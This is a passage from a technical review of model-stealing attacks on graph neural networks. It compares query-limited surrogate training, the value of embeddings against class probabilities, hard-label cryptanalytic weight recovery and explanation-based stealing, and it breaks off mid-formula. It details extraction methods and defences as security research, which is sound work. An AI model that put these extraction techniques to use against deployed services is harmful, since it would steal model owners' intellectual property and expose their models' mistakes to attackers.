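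Podhajski and colleagues attribute the larger gains on the last three networks to the transductive setting, where the encoder also trains on the test nodes and their links. But no network appears in both settings, so the difference could equally come from the networks themselves. An attacker can't assume a random encoder will work on an inductive victim whose data resembles Cora.

Clustering helps because a surrogate can't learn a class that is missing from the answers. If Cora's seven classes were equally common, ten random queries would cover only 5.5 of them on average. Podhajski and colleagues found that clustered queries on Coauthor CS covered more classes than random ones at small budgets, but the difference disappeared as the budget grew.

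### A hundred queries on five networks

The main inductive experiments allow 100 queries. The victim is a five-layer GraphSAGE model that returns only classes, and all the surrogates are GCNs. Podhajski and colleagues also reran two earlier attacks that receive embeddings, one by Shen and colleagues (2022) and the one in *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* (2024). Each cell gives accuracy, then fidelity, in per cent.

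| Attack | Reddit | Coauthor CS | Physics | Photo | WikiCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim (accuracy only) | 94.8 | 93.9 | 96.0 | 93.0 | 72.5 |
| Whole GCN trained, random queries | 47.0 / 47.0 | 73.6 / 74.5 | 89.9 / 91.1 | 81.2 / 83.3 | 61.6 / 71.0 |
| Random encoder, random queries | 76.9 / 77.0 | 74.2 / 74.5 | 86.0 / 87.8 | 85.0 / 87.8 | 63.0 / 71.4 |
| Random encoder, clustered queries | 82.5 / 82.7 | 78.4 / 79.2 | 91.2 / 92.7 | 86.8 / 89.8 | 65.5 / 73.6 |
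| Embedding attack, 2022 | 77.2 / 77.0 | 77.7 / 78.7 | 90.6 / 91.6 | 84.4 / 86.3 | 64.9 / 81.0 |
| Embedding attack, 2024 | 79.9 / 79.5 | 78.0 / 78.1 | 89.9 / 89.1 | 84.0 / 84.2 | 64.0 / 70.0 |
| StealGNN | 13.6 / 19.5 | 24.8 / 27.1 | 55.5 / 54.9 | 24.9 / 24.9 | 38.6 / 40.8 |

Clustering raised the random encoder's accuracy by 1.8 to 5.6 points. StealGNN's poor results are weak evidence of how well the attack works, because 100 answers cover less than half of one of its usual query graphs.

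Podhajski and colleagues highlight their result on Physics, where their attack reached 91% accuracy with 100 queries. They write that the best earlier method needed about 5,000 queries, embeddings and roughly 15 times the computing to do about as well. Their own results don't support a fiftyfold saving in queries. With the same 100 queries and the same type of surrogate, the 2022 attack reached 90.6%, only 0.6 points less, and the standard deviations were 0.4 and 0.5 points. Their experiments stop at 500 queries, so they report no result at 5,000.

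The earlier attacks did fall behind when they used the surrogate designs from their original papers, reaching 86.9% to 88.2% on Physics with 100 queries. Most of that gap therefore comes from the surrogate's design, and the earlier attacks could have used a GCN too. The evidence that the new attack needs less computing is stronger. It took 6 seconds on Physics and 23 seconds on Photo, using one ordinary processor, and the earlier attacks took between 5 and 46 times as long.

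Physics is also an easy network. Training a GCN on the answers to 100 random queries gave 89.9%, so the new method added 1.3 points. In CEGA's experiments on the same network, 100 selected queries gave 93.9% and 100 random ones gave 91.5%, although the victim model was different and the attacker received class probabilities. The new method made a much larger difference on Reddit, where it raised accuracy from 47.0% to 82.5%.

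Podhajski and colleagues also did not train the whole GCN on clustered queries. That combination might have done best of all, because training the whole network beat the random encoder by 3.9 points on Physics when both used random queries.

### Ten queries on citation networks

The transductive experiments allow only ten queries. The next table shows accuracy against a GCN victim, with a GIN as the surrogate.

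| Attack | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 83.3% | 72.1% | 80.0% |
| Whole GIN trained, random queries | 39.1% | 37.8% | 57.1% |
| Self-supervised encoder, random queries | 52.7% | 63.3% | 69.1% |
| Self-supervised encoder, clustered queries | 57.7% | 65.6% | 69.9% |

Most of the improvement came from self-supervised training, which added 12 to 26 points. Clustering added at most 5 points here, but it added more when the surrogate was a GCN and the victim was a GAT. In that experiment, the self-supervised encoder raised accuracy on Cora from 38.2% to 54.7%, and adding clustering raised it to 64.3%.

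The best attacks came within about 7 points of the victim model on Citeseer but remained far behind on Cora. Even ten well-chosen queries can barely cover Cora's seven classes.

Both steps use unlabelled data beyond the nodes the attacker queries. The self-supervised encoder trains on the entire graph, and clustering selects nodes from all of it. A query cap doesn't limit this data, but collecting it may be harder than sending the queries. The extra data matters less in the inductive setting, where the random encoder needs no training, but an attacker with only 100 nodes and their neighbourhoods would still lose the benefit of clustering, which was 1.8 to 5.6 points.

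### Other ways to choose, and worse conditions

Podhajski and colleagues also compared K-means with five other ways of choosing 100 queries. The table adds random queries from the main experiment.

| Method | Accuracy: Physics | Coauthor CS |
|---|---|---|
| K-means | 91.2% | 78.4% |
| Herding (keeps the average of the chosen nodes close to that of all nodes) | 88.4% | 76.1% |
| Random | 86.0% | 74.2% |
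| Margin (two most likely classes almost equal) | 82.7% | 75.4% |
| K-centre greedy (covers outlying nodes) | 77.3% | 54.5% |
| Farthest-first (node farthest from those already chosen) | 77.0% | 54.5% |
| Entropy | 56.4% | 57.9% |

Four of the five alternatives did worse than random queries on Physics. Methods that select unusual nodes did especially badly, probably because a surrogate trained on only 100 examples needs typical ones first.

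Entropy came last on Physics, although uncertainty, which CEGA also measures by entropy, was CEGA's most valuable criterion. The likely reason is that entropy's usefulness depends on the quality of the model that supplies the probabilities. CEGA starts with examples of every class and updates its surrogate after each answer. Without those initial examples, a model may be most uncertain about nodes that are merely unusual.

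Another test removed edges from Physics. Accuracy was 88.5% with 30% of the edges removed, 88.2% with half removed, 81.5% with 90% removed and 77.3% with all removed. The study compares these results with the same doubtful baseline it used for altered features. Fidelity with 30% of the edges removed was higher than this baseline (89.6% against 84.1%), so the edge tests probably used the normal victim, not the noisy one. Compared with the main result of 91.2%, accuracy fell by 3 points with half the edges removed and by 14 with all of them removed.

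Podhajski and colleagues also tested a defence in which the victim returns a wrong class 10% of the time. It reduced the surrogate's accuracy by only 0.5 to 4.3 points across the five networks, too little to justify giving the owner's paying customers the same wrong answers. Fidelity fell by about 8 to 12 points on every network except WikiCS, but much of that drop probably reflects the victim's random errors, which no surrogate could predict.

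The study also reports McNemar's test on 70 test nodes as evidence of copying, treating higher p-values as greater similarity. On Physics, the new attack had a p-value of 0.30, and no other attack exceeded 0.07. But the test checks whether two models make mistakes equally often, not whether they make the same mistakes. In the ten-node example from the first section, surrogate Q had the same accuracy as the victim but disagreed with it on four nodes, and McNemar's test would find no difference between them.

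### A copy of the victim, or a hundred labels?

An attacker who queries 100 nodes gets 100 labelled nodes, which a human annotator could also provide. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* (Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) compared these two sources of labels for images and text. The same model was trained on the same inputs three times, with the victim's class probabilities, the victim's predicted classes and the true labels as targets. The resulting models were almost equally accurate and learned equally fast. The paper concludes that the victim mostly supplies labels, and that an attacker's access to suitable data matters more than the method for choosing queries.

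Neither Wang and colleagues nor Podhajski and colleagues report this control for GNNs, but we can estimate its result on Physics. The victim is 96.0% accurate on that dataset, so about 96 of its 100 answers would be the true labels. An attacker who queried the victim and one who paid an annotator would therefore train on sets that differ in only about four labels. A hundred answers from five classes also contain at most 100 · log₂ 5 ≈ 232 bits of information, far too little to describe the victim's weights. Most of what the surrogate learns must come from the attacker's own graph.

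On WikiCS the victim is 72.5% accurate, so about 27 of 100 answers would be wrong. These errors are specific to the victim, and a surrogate trained on them can learn some of the victim's behaviour.

Fidelity shows how much of this behaviour the surrogate picked up. When two models agree on a node, either both are right or both make the same mistake. The share of nodes on which both are right can't exceed the surrogate's accuracy, so

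shared mistakes ≥ fidelity − accuracy

On Physics, the attack with clustered queries shares mistakes with the victim on at least 1.5% of nodes (92.7 − 91.2). This is weak evidence of copying, because Attack-3, which sends no queries, shares mistakes with its victim on at least 1.9% of nodes on Pubmed.

On WikiCS, the minimum is 8.1% for clustered queries and 16.1% for the 2022 attack with embeddings, while the victim is wrong on 27.5% of nodes. The two surrogates are about equally accurate (65.5% and 64.9%), but the 2022 attack's surrogate copies the victim more closely. This contradicts Podhajski and colleagues' claim that their method consistently beats earlier ones on both accuracy and fidelity. The results also show that 100 queries can be enough to steal a model but not enough for reconnaissance, where the attacker wants to know the victim's mistakes.

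CEGA's results on Cora-Full look most like copying. With 1,400 answers, the surrogate classified only 52.7% of papers correctly but agreed with the victim on 77.9%, so the two made the same mistake on at least 25% of papers. With random queries, that minimum was almost the same, at 24%, so the answers probably mattered more than how CEGA chose them. Training a surrogate on true labels for the same papers would show how many of these mistakes come from the victim rather than the difficulty of distinguishing 70 classes.

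Whether stealing is worthwhile then depends on the price of labels. Shafran and colleagues cite a rate of 4 cents per image from Amazon's labelling service, so 100 labels would cost $4. Labelling physicists by research field takes more expertise, but 100 labels would still be affordable. Medical labels, as Shafran and colleagues point out, are much more expensive. Fraud labels are even harder to get, because an outside annotator usually can't tell which accounts later turned out to be fraudulent. An attacker without access to those outcomes may only be able to get labels from the victim.

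## What do embeddings reveal that class probabilities do not?

An attacker learns little about the victim model's own behaviour from a hundred predicted classes, but many services return more than a class. An embedding often has 64 to 256 numbers, while the class probabilities for a network like Pubmed have three. Published results only partly support the natural expectation that embeddings reveal more about the model.

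### What each output contains

Suppose a victim model sorts papers into biology and economics, and gives each paper an embedding of three numbers. Its last layer uses the first number as the biology score and the second as the economics score, and ignores the third.

| Paper | Embedding | Class probabilities (biology, economics) |
|---|---|---|
| D | (1, 2, 0) | 0.27, 0.73 |
| E | (1, 2, 5) | 0.27, 0.73 |
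| F | (4, 5, 0) | 0.27, 0.73 |

Papers D, E and F have identical class probabilities but different embeddings. D and E differ only in the number that the last layer ignores, which might reflect whether a paper is theoretical or experimental. F's two scores are each 3 points higher than D's, but softmax depends only on the difference between a paper's two scores. An attacker can therefore tell the three papers apart from their embeddings but not from their probabilities.

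But the embedding also leaves something out. If h is the embedding and W the weights of the last layer, the victim computes

class probabilities = softmax( h · W )

An attacker who receives the embedding h doesn't know the classifier weights W. Given (1, 2, 0), they can't tell which number counts towards biology or where the decision boundary between the classes lies. With class probabilities, the attacker can see the victim model's decision directly.

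### One attack for three outputs

Shen and colleagues use the same procedure for embeddings, class probabilities and t-SNE projections:

1. The attacker submits the query graph and records a vector r(v) for each node v. An embedding has 64, 128 or 256 numbers, a set of class probabilities has one per class, and a projection has two.
2. The attacker trains a GNN, g′, to reproduce these vectors. Over the n query nodes, it minimises the average distance (1/n) · Σ ‖ g′(v) − r(v) ‖.
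3. The attacker freezes this GNN and trains a small classifier that turns its vectors into classes. The classifier learns from the true labels of the query nodes.

The GNN and the classifier together form the surrogate. With class probabilities, the attacker could skip the third step and choose the most probable class.

Using the third step for every output keeps the procedure uniform, but it probably lowers fidelity when the victim returns probabilities. If the victim gives many biology papers 0.45 for biology and 0.55 for economics, the classifier can learn from the true labels that such scores usually mean biology. The surrogate then becomes more accurate but no longer repeats the victim's mistake.

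### How true labels blur the results

This attacker has more true labels than the model's owner, so the surrogate's fidelity comes partly from those labels and partly from the victim's outputs.

A zero-query baseline trained on the same nodes, edges and true labels would show how much the victim's outputs contribute to the attack, but the study doesn't include one. If that baseline agreed with the victim on 90% of test papers and the full attack reached 94%, the outputs would have contributed 4 percentage points.

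Another control would replace the GNN from the second step with one that has random weights and keep the third step unchanged. This control might also reach high accuracy, since the random encoders from the previous section reached 93.7% on Coauthor Physics and 92.0% on Photo with true labels. Shen and colleagues used the same two datasets but called them Coauthor and Amazon. With embeddings and a GraphSAGE surrogate, their attack reached 93.2% to 95.0% on Coauthor and 89.0% to 92.5% on Amazon. The studies split the data differently, but the attacker's own graph and labels could plausibly account for most of the attack's accuracy.

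Comparing outputs with one another is more reliable, because the attacker has the same labels each time. But the labels can still hide differences between outputs, since they partly make up for an uninformative one.

The victim's mistakes are better evidence of what the surrogate copies, because true labels teach the surrogate to avoid them. When both models are GraphSAGE on Pubmed, the victim is wrong on 9.1% of papers. The surrogate repeats the victim's mistakes on at least 4.4% of papers with projections, 5.3% with class probabilities and 6.0% with embeddings (fidelity minus accuracy). Embeddings seem to carry over slightly more of the victim's mistakes, although any model would probably misclassify some of these papers.

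True labels also weaken the study's test of a defence, in which Shen and colleagues added random noise to the outputs on ACM. Noise in the projections lowered the surrogate's accuracy only at standard deviations above 7, and noise in the embeddings had little effect. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* reports similarly small effects. But the surrogate's classifier learns from the true labels, which the noise doesn't change. Even if noise made the embeddings worthless, the attacker would still have something like a random encoder with a well-trained classifier, which can be quite accurate. Fidelity would have been a more informative measure, but both studies report only accuracy for this test.

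### Embeddings and probabilities are close

The table shows fidelity when the victim and surrogate are both GraphSAGE models and the attacker has real edges. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* reports the rerun, which uses separate test nodes.

| Network | Original: projection | Original: probabilities | Original: embeddings | Rerun: projection | Rerun: probabilities | Rerun: embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
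| Pubmed | 88.8% | 92.4% | 94.1% | 93.6% | 96.4% | 96.7% |
| DBLP | 74.8% | 88.4% | 90.4% | 83.6% | 89.9% | 90.3% |
| Citeseer | 70.7% | 90.9% | 91.4% | 68.0% | 89.5% | 88.5% |
| Coauthor | 84.4% | 97.4% | 97.0% | 77.6% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| ACM | 93.6% | 93.2% | 94.1% | 93.1% | 93.5% | 88.9% |
| Amazon | 74.1% | 91.6% | 94.1% | 76.3% | 91.3% | 93.1% |

In the original experiments, embeddings gave the highest fidelity on five of the six networks, but their lead over probabilities was never more than 2.5 points. In the rerun, they were ahead on only three networks.

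Embeddings do no better than class probabilities when the victim and surrogate designs vary. Shen and colleagues tested three of each on six networks, which gives 54 comparisons with real edges. Embeddings had higher fidelity in 27, probabilities in 26, and one was a tie. In the rerun, probabilities led by 30 to 23, again with one tie. Shen and colleagues list the attack on embeddings as easier than the one on probabilities, but their results don't show this.

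Projections were clearly worse. In the original experiments, they beat class probabilities in only two of 54 comparisons, both on the ACM dataset and by less than half a point.

### When probabilities win

Probabilities had one of their largest advantages over embeddings on ACM, with a GAT victim and a GraphSAGE surrogate. Fidelity was 93.1% with probabilities and 88.8% with embeddings. Even projections gave higher fidelity than embeddings, at 90.3%.

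One likely reason is that an embedding reflects how the victim combines neighbours, and a surrogate that combines them differently may be unable to reproduce it. Class probabilities mean the same thing in every design. When the ACM attacker used a GIN surrogate instead, the gap disappeared (92.5% with probabilities, 93.0% with embeddings).

The results for GraphSAGE victims fit this explanation best:

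| Surrogate design | Networks where embeddings led, original | Networks where embeddings led, rerun |
|---|---|---|
| GraphSAGE | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| GIN | 1 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| GAT | 1 of 6 | 2 of 6 |

The pattern is less consistent for other victims. When the victim and surrogate were both GATs, embeddings led on five networks in the original study but on only two in the rerun. An attacker usually doesn't know the victim's design, so they can't count on choosing a surrogate that matches it.

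What an embedding reveals also depends on which layer of the victim produces it. The GraphSAGE victims compute an embedding and then apply a linear layer, so each node's embedding determines its class. The GIN and GAT victims pass messages once more after computing the embedding, so a node's class probabilities also depend on its neighbours' embeddings. The attacker's classifier can't repeat this last step, even if the surrogate reproduces every embedding perfectly, because it classifies each node from its own embedding alone.

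This can't be the whole explanation, because embeddings still led in 12 of the 18 original comparisons with GAT victims. The training objective may also matter. A surrogate that has to match 256 numbers is trained partly to reproduce differences that don't affect the class, such as the one between papers D and E.

### Why the number of dimensions is a poor guide

Pubmed has three classes whose probabilities add up to 1, so the attacker receives only two independent numbers, as many as a t-SNE projection provides. The table shows fidelity on Pubmed with a GraphSAGE surrogate.

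| Victim | Projection (2 numbers) | Probabilities (2 independent numbers) | Embedding (64 or more numbers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | 84.6% | 90.3% | 90.6% |
| GAT | 73.3% | 89.8% | 90.5% |
| GraphSAGE | 88.8% | 92.4% | 94.1% |

Switching from projections to probabilities raised fidelity by 4 to 17 points, although the attacker received no more numbers. Switching from probabilities to embeddings gave the attacker at least 62 more numbers but raised fidelity by less than 2 points.

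In principle, the number of dimensions doesn't limit how much information an output can hold. For example, alternating the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 stores both values in the single number 0.1324. An output's usefulness to an attacker depends on whether a surrogate can learn to predict its numbers and whether those numbers help determine the class.

t-SNE coordinates are hard to predict because of how the method computes them. For each pair of nodes in a batch, it converts the distance between their embeddings into a similarity p, which is high for close neighbours. It then places the nodes on a plane and calculates a second similarity q from their distances there:

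q(i, j) = (1 + ‖ yᵢ − yⱼ ‖²)⁻¹ / Σ over all pairs k, l of (1 + ‖ yₖ − yₗ ‖²)⁻¹

Here yᵢ is the position of node i on the plane. t-SNE moves the nodes until the values of q match those of p as closely as possible.

The formula uses only the distances between nodes, so shifting, rotating or mirroring the whole picture makes it no better or worse. A node at (12, −3) in one run may end up at (−7, 10) in the next if the method starts from different random positions. The sum in the formula also covers the entire batch, so adding nodes can move all the others. Two nodes in different batches can therefore have the same embedding but very different coordinates.

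An inductive victim model calculates class probabilities from a node and its neighbourhood by a fixed rule, so a probability of 0.7 means the same thing in every batch, and the surrogate can learn the rule. No such rule links a neighbourhood to its t-SNE coordinates, so the surrogate can learn only the layout of one particular plot.

Such a picture can still be useful because nodes with similar embeddings usually end up close together. Classes therefore often form clusters, and the attacker's true labels show which cluster belongs to which class. This probably explains why projections worked so well on ACM. However, projections give less reliable results. On Pubmed, the standard deviation of fidelity between runs was 3.4 to 4.5 points with projections and at most 0.4 with the other two outputs.

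Because each projection depends on its batch, a service might also defend itself by limiting batch size and starting every projection from new random positions. An attacker who sends ten batches would then receive ten projections that aren't aligned with each other. The attacker could try to align them by including some of the same nodes in each batch, but this would use up part of the query budget. Shen and colleagues don't test such a limit.

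### Comparing nodes with one another

*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* changes the second step of the attack and keeps the classifier that learns from true labels. In the new step, the surrogate uses contrastive learning to learn which of its vectors belongs to which of the victim's, instead of copying each vector separately.

A small network first maps the outputs of both models into a common space. There, tᵢ is the victim's vector for node i and sᵢ is the surrogate's. The attacker minimises

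J = −(1/2n) · Σ over i of [ ℓᵢ(t, s) + ℓᵢ(s, t) ]

where

ℓᵢ(x, y) = log( exp(c(xᵢ, yᵢ)/τ) / ( Σ over k of exp(c(xᵢ, yₖ)/τ) + Σ over k ≠ i of exp(c(yᵢ, yₖ)/τ) ) )

The function c is cosine similarity, and the constant τ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how strongly differences in similarity count. The numerator rewards the surrogate for matching the victim on the same node. The denominator penalises similarity between different nodes, across the two models and within one of them.

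Suppose there are two nodes, and the victim's vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1). The table leaves out the small mapping network.

| Surrogate's vector for node 1 | Surrogate's vector for node 2 | Loss J |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.55 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1.19 |
| (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1.55 |

The loss is lowest when both of the surrogate's vectors match the victim's, higher when the surrogate gives both nodes the same vector, and highest when it swaps them. Each answer from the victim therefore trains the surrogate to match one node's vector and to keep the vectors of all other nodes different from it.

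### Altered graphs

The attack also gets more training examples from each output. The attacker queries the victim model with a graph once, then trains the surrogate to match the original outputs on altered versions of that graph. To make these versions, the attacker hides features with 50% probability, removes edges with 10% probability, and changes the adjacency matrix based on the graph's frequencies.

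A frequency describes how much a pattern of values changes along the edges. For two linked nodes, the values (1, 1) have a frequency of 0 because nothing changes along the edge, while (1, −1) have the maximum frequency of 2. The attack alters high frequencies (1 to 2) more than low ones (0 to 1), so the surrogate should learn to rely on what linked nodes have in common and ignore small differences between them.

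This assumes that the victim's outputs would be similar for the altered graphs, which is not always true. In the three-paper example from the first section, removing the link between B and C changed the victim's prediction for A from economics to biology. The attack would train the surrogate to predict economics in both cases. Ignoring such changes may improve the surrogate's accuracy but can make it a less faithful copy.

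### More accurate, often less faithful

The results fit this concern. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* compares the contrastive attack with its rerun of Shen and colleagues' attack. With real edges, there are 18 comparisons for each victim design and output. The table shows how often the contrastive attack did better.

| Output | Higher accuracy, all victims | Higher fidelity, GIN victim | Higher fidelity, GAT victim | Higher fidelity, GraphSAGE victim |
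|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 39 of 54 | 15 of 18 | 1 of 18 | 2 of 18 |
| Embeddings | 36 of 54 | 14 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 1 of 18 |
| t-SNE projections | 47 of 54 | 12 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 11 of 18 |

Overall, the contrastive attack had higher accuracy in 122 of 162 comparisons but higher fidelity in only 72, yet the abstract claims better accuracy and fidelity on all benchmarks. The main text presents only the results for GIN victims and describes those for GAT and GraphSAGE victims as similar, although their fidelity results are mostly the opposite.

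Some gains against GIN victims were large. On ACM, the fidelity of a GAT surrogate trained on class probabilities rose from 74.4% to 93.4%. Against a GraphSAGE victim on Pubmed, the accuracy of a GraphSAGE surrogate trained on embeddings rose slightly, from 85.3% to 85.8%, but its fidelity fell from 96.7% to 90.5%. The new attack is therefore often better for stealing an accurate model but worse for reconnaissance, which requires matching the victim's predictions.

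Attacks using projections benefited most consistently from the contrastive loss. This may be because the loss compares nodes with one another, and only relative positions have meaning in a projection.

Embeddings again offered no advantage over class probabilities. With the contrastive attack, probabilities gave higher fidelity in 47 of 54 comparisons, embeddings did in six, and one was a tie. The third step may explain part of this, because with probabilities the classifier receives only three to eight numbers per node, all about the victim's classes. An embedding contains many more numbers, which makes it easier for the classifier to fit the true labels where they differ from the victim's predictions.

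### The claim of half the queries

*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* also claims to match the earlier attack with half the queries. In the published test, on Citeseer with a GIN victim, the earlier attack queried 30% of the nodes, or about 1,270 papers, and the new one needed about 635 to match the earlier attack's best surrogate.

The claim covers class probabilities and embeddings, but for projections it holds only when the surrogate is a GAT. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* states that GIN and GraphSAGE surrogates need closer to the full 30% budget. Even with the full budget, however, GraphSAGE reached only 64.8% fidelity, below the 73.3% reached by the earlier attack's best surrogate.

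The saving doesn't extend to every victim either. On the same network, the contrastive attack had lower fidelity than the earlier attack against GAT and GraphSAGE victims, even with the full budget. With class probabilities, for example, its best surrogate reached 86.3% fidelity against the GAT victim, compared with 91.0% for the earlier attack. On Pubmed, the contrastive attack had lower fidelity even against the GIN victim when the output was class probabilities or embeddings.

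Halving the queries is also a smaller improvement than it sounds. In Shen and colleagues' budget test on Pubmed, accuracy rose by only about one point for each doubling of the queries, so an attack that is one point more accurate at every budget would need only half the queries to match the less accurate attack's results. The experiments always use the contrastive loss and the altered graphs together, so it is unclear which one produces the saving.

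### When a service has reason to return embeddings

A bank checking whether an account looks fraudulent needs a class or a probability. It cannot use an embedding without a classifier, so a fraud-detection service can withhold embeddings with little inconvenience to its customers.

Other customers need the embeddings themselves. Shen and colleagues list several such cases:

- **Transfer learning:** customers use the embeddings to train a model for a task of their own.
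- **Fine-tuning:** customers adapt a pretrained GNN to their data.
- **Federated learning:** several organisations train a joint model without pooling their data.
- **Split models:** one part of a model runs on the customer's computer and the other in the cloud, and embeddings pass between them.

Xu and colleagues attacked GraphCLIP, a foundation model whose embeddings customers can use with classes they choose. An attacker does not need true labels to copy its graph encoder.

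Newer work has not settled how much embeddings add for ordinary GNNs. In their 2026 benchmark, Zhao and colleagues consider services that return labels or confidence scores, but not embeddings. They also tested whether richer outputs make a stolen copy easier to recognise by its watermark, a hidden response to secret inputs that the owner builds into the model. On RomanEmpire, a network in which most linked nodes belong to different classes, one watermark appeared in at most 5.9% of checks on the copy, regardless of query budget or output type.

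Agreement on one set of classes is also too narrow a measure of theft for a service that sells embeddings. A customer could use the third number in the embeddings of papers D and E to separate theoretical papers from experimental ones, but couldn't do this with their class probabilities. A stolen encoder that reproduces that number could compete with the owner's service on tasks the owner never trained for. Neither Shen and colleagues nor *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks* tests stolen encoders on a second task, so their experiments can't measure this advantage of embeddings.

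## How much can be taken from class labels alone, and what do explanations add?

A service can reveal less than embeddings or class probabilities by returning only the predicted class. Some services reveal more by returning with each prediction an explanation of which parts of the graph mattered most.

### What a label contains

With C classes, one label contains at most log₂ C bits of information. That is 1.58 bits on Pubmed, which has three classes, and 2.81 bits on Cora, which has seven. A label contains less if the attacker can partly predict it. Suppose the attacker is 90% sure of the victim's answer for a Pubmed paper and thinks the other two classes are equally likely. On average, the answer then contains

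0.9 · log₂(1/0.9) + 2 · 0.05 · log₂(1/0.05) ≈ 0.57 bits

A two-layer GCN for Cora with 16 hidden neurons has 1,433 · 16 + 16 · 7 = 23,040 weights. At 32 bits each, they take up about 737,000 bits, so an attacker would need at least 263,000 labels to determine them all. Attack-0 used about 680 labels, or at most 1,900 bits, and still reached 89.6% fidelity.

Class labels alone are enough to copy a model because the surrogate learns mostly from the attacker's own graph, as in the attacks under tight query caps. Papers with similar words and neighbours usually share a class, so one label helps to classify many of them. The attack by Podhajski and colleagues and the data-free StealGNN also work with labels alone.

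An attacker who can send unlimited queries and choose any input can learn far more. Suppose the victim model outputs "economics" when a certain feature is 0 and "biology" when it is 1. A query at 0.5 shows which half of the range contains the point where the label changes, and each further query halves the remaining range. After twenty queries, the attacker knows the point to within a millionth. The attacker can measure the decision boundary between two classes this way, and the boundary's shape depends on the victim's weights.

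### Calculating the weights from the boundary

*Polynomial-Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Graph Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2026) uses such measurements to calculate a GNN's weights instead of training a surrogate. "Hard-label" means the service returns only the class. The method builds on *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Deep Neural Networks in the Hard-Label Setting* (Carlini, Chávez-Saab et al.), which treated the weights of ordinary ReLU networks like the secret key of a cipher and recovered nearly a million of them.

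A small example shows the geometry. A model sorts unconnected papers into biology, economics and physics using two features, p for "protein" and m for "market". One of its neurons computes

ReLU( p + 2m − 6 )

This neuron is off, meaning it outputs zero, on one side of the line p + 2m = 6, and it is on at the other side. As long as no neuron switches, the class scores are linear functions of the features, so a decision boundary can bend only where a neuron switches.

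Suppose the attacker finds that the boundary between biology and economics bends at (2, 2), and the one between economics and physics bends at (4, 1). If the same neuron caused both bends, its switching line passes through both points. The only such line is p + 2m = 6, so the attacker has found the neuron's weights, (1, 2), up to a common factor. Such points, where a decision boundary meets a neuron's switching line, are called dual points.

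Li and colleagues' attack has four stages:

1. The attacker searches for dual points on the boundaries between pairs of classes.
2. Singular value decomposition (SVD), which finds the independent directions in a set of vectors, yields each neuron's weights up to sign and scale.
3. The attacker compares distances on the two sides of the switching line to work out on which side the neuron is on. This fixes the sign.
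4. The unknown scale factors carry through the layers and cancel at the output.

The last stage works because of a property of the GCN formula. Let D be a diagonal matrix of positive scale factors, one per neuron. If the attacker recovers W0 · D instead of W0, the next layer comes out as D⁻¹ · W1, and

Â · ReLU( Â · X · W0 · D ) · D⁻¹ · W1 = Â · ReLU( Â · X · W0 ) · W1

Positive scale factors pass unchanged through ReLU and also through Â, because Â mixes values across nodes but not across neurons. The attacker therefore gets the victim's scores for every graph without knowing the scale factors, which no attacker could recover, as Jagielski and colleagues pointed out.

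### What message passing complicates

Li and colleagues list three obstacles that don't arise with ordinary networks: the queried nodes influence one another, the attacker can't see how the model combines neighbours, and message passing makes signs and scales ambiguous.

Two linked nodes in a GCN illustrate the first two. Each node has two connections, including one to itself, so every entry of Â is ½ and both nodes receive the average of the two feature vectors. If the attacker adds 2 to a feature of one node and subtracts 2 from the same feature of the other, the average stays the same, and so does the model's output. In models that treat a node differently from its neighbours, such as GraphSAGE, a bend in one node's decision boundary can come from a neuron switching on or off at either node.

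Li and colleagues control this by always querying two nodes in a fixed order. The attacker must be able to set both nodes' features freely and in very small steps. A service that accepts only whole word counts would not allow this, nor would a social network that answers only for existing accounts.

An attacker could avoid the problem altogether if the target is a GCN and its service accepts isolated nodes. A GCN with no neighbours to mix in is an ordinary neural network, so the older attack should apply directly. As with StealGNN, isolated nodes would not be enough against GraphSAGE or GAT. Even two connected nodes may not be enough to identify how a model combines neighbours, because the sum, mean and maximum of a single neighbour are the same. The attacker would have to know the rule or test it on larger graphs.

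### Exact recovery is expensive

Li and colleagues copied OGB-Arxiv models with up to 10,660 weights, and the copies gave the same class as the victims for all 8,171 nodes tested. If those nodes were a random sample, the true rate of disagreement is very probably below 0.04%. No trained surrogate in the earlier sections matched its victim nearly as closely.

The attack used 48.68 million node queries, or about 4,600 per weight if this total refers to the largest model. StealGNN reached 80.8% fidelity on the same network, against a different victim, with perhaps 125,000 labels. Sending 48.68 million queries would take 13.5 hours at a thousand a second, but 133 years under a cap of a thousand a day. The target models were also small, with fewer than half as many weights as the Cora model above.

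"Polynomial time" in the paper's title means that the attack's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. This rules out exponential growth, but the attack can still be very slow. Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) note in *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* that in Carlini and colleagues' attack, the time to group dual points by neuron grows as n² · d³. Apparently n is the number of dual points and d is the width of the layer, so doubling both makes this step take 32 times as long.

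Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, dispute the claim that extraction from class labels alone takes polynomially many queries. They argue that the number of queries needed to recover a particular neuron's weights directly can grow exponentially with the neuron's depth in the network, and they propose combining information across layers instead. Their objection concerns ordinary networks and may matter less for GNNs, which often have only two or three layers, but Li and colleagues' largest test is too small to settle how the number of queries grows.

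An attacker who only wants a working classifier can train a surrogate with far less effort than exact recovery takes. Exact recovery makes sense for reconnaissance, because it also reproduces the victim model's mistakes on unusual inputs missing from a surrogate's training data.

### Stealing with importance scores

Explanations give an attacker more information per query than class labels alone. *How Explanations Leak the Decision Logic* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2025) attacks models that classify whole molecules, for example by whether they act against cancer cells. For each molecule, the service returns a prediction and an importance score for every atom. A ranking of 30 atoms by importance can contain up to log₂(30!) ≈ 108 bits, while a two-class label contains at most one.

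Their attack, EGSteal, trains the surrogate to rank the atoms as the service does. The surrogate calculates its own scores with a method called Graph-CAM:

E(v) = Σ over k of wₖ · Fₖ(v)

Here Fₖ(v) is the k-th number in atom v's embedding, and wₖ is the weight that the last layer gives this number for the predicted class. For every pair of atoms in which the service ranks i above j, the surrogate incurs the loss

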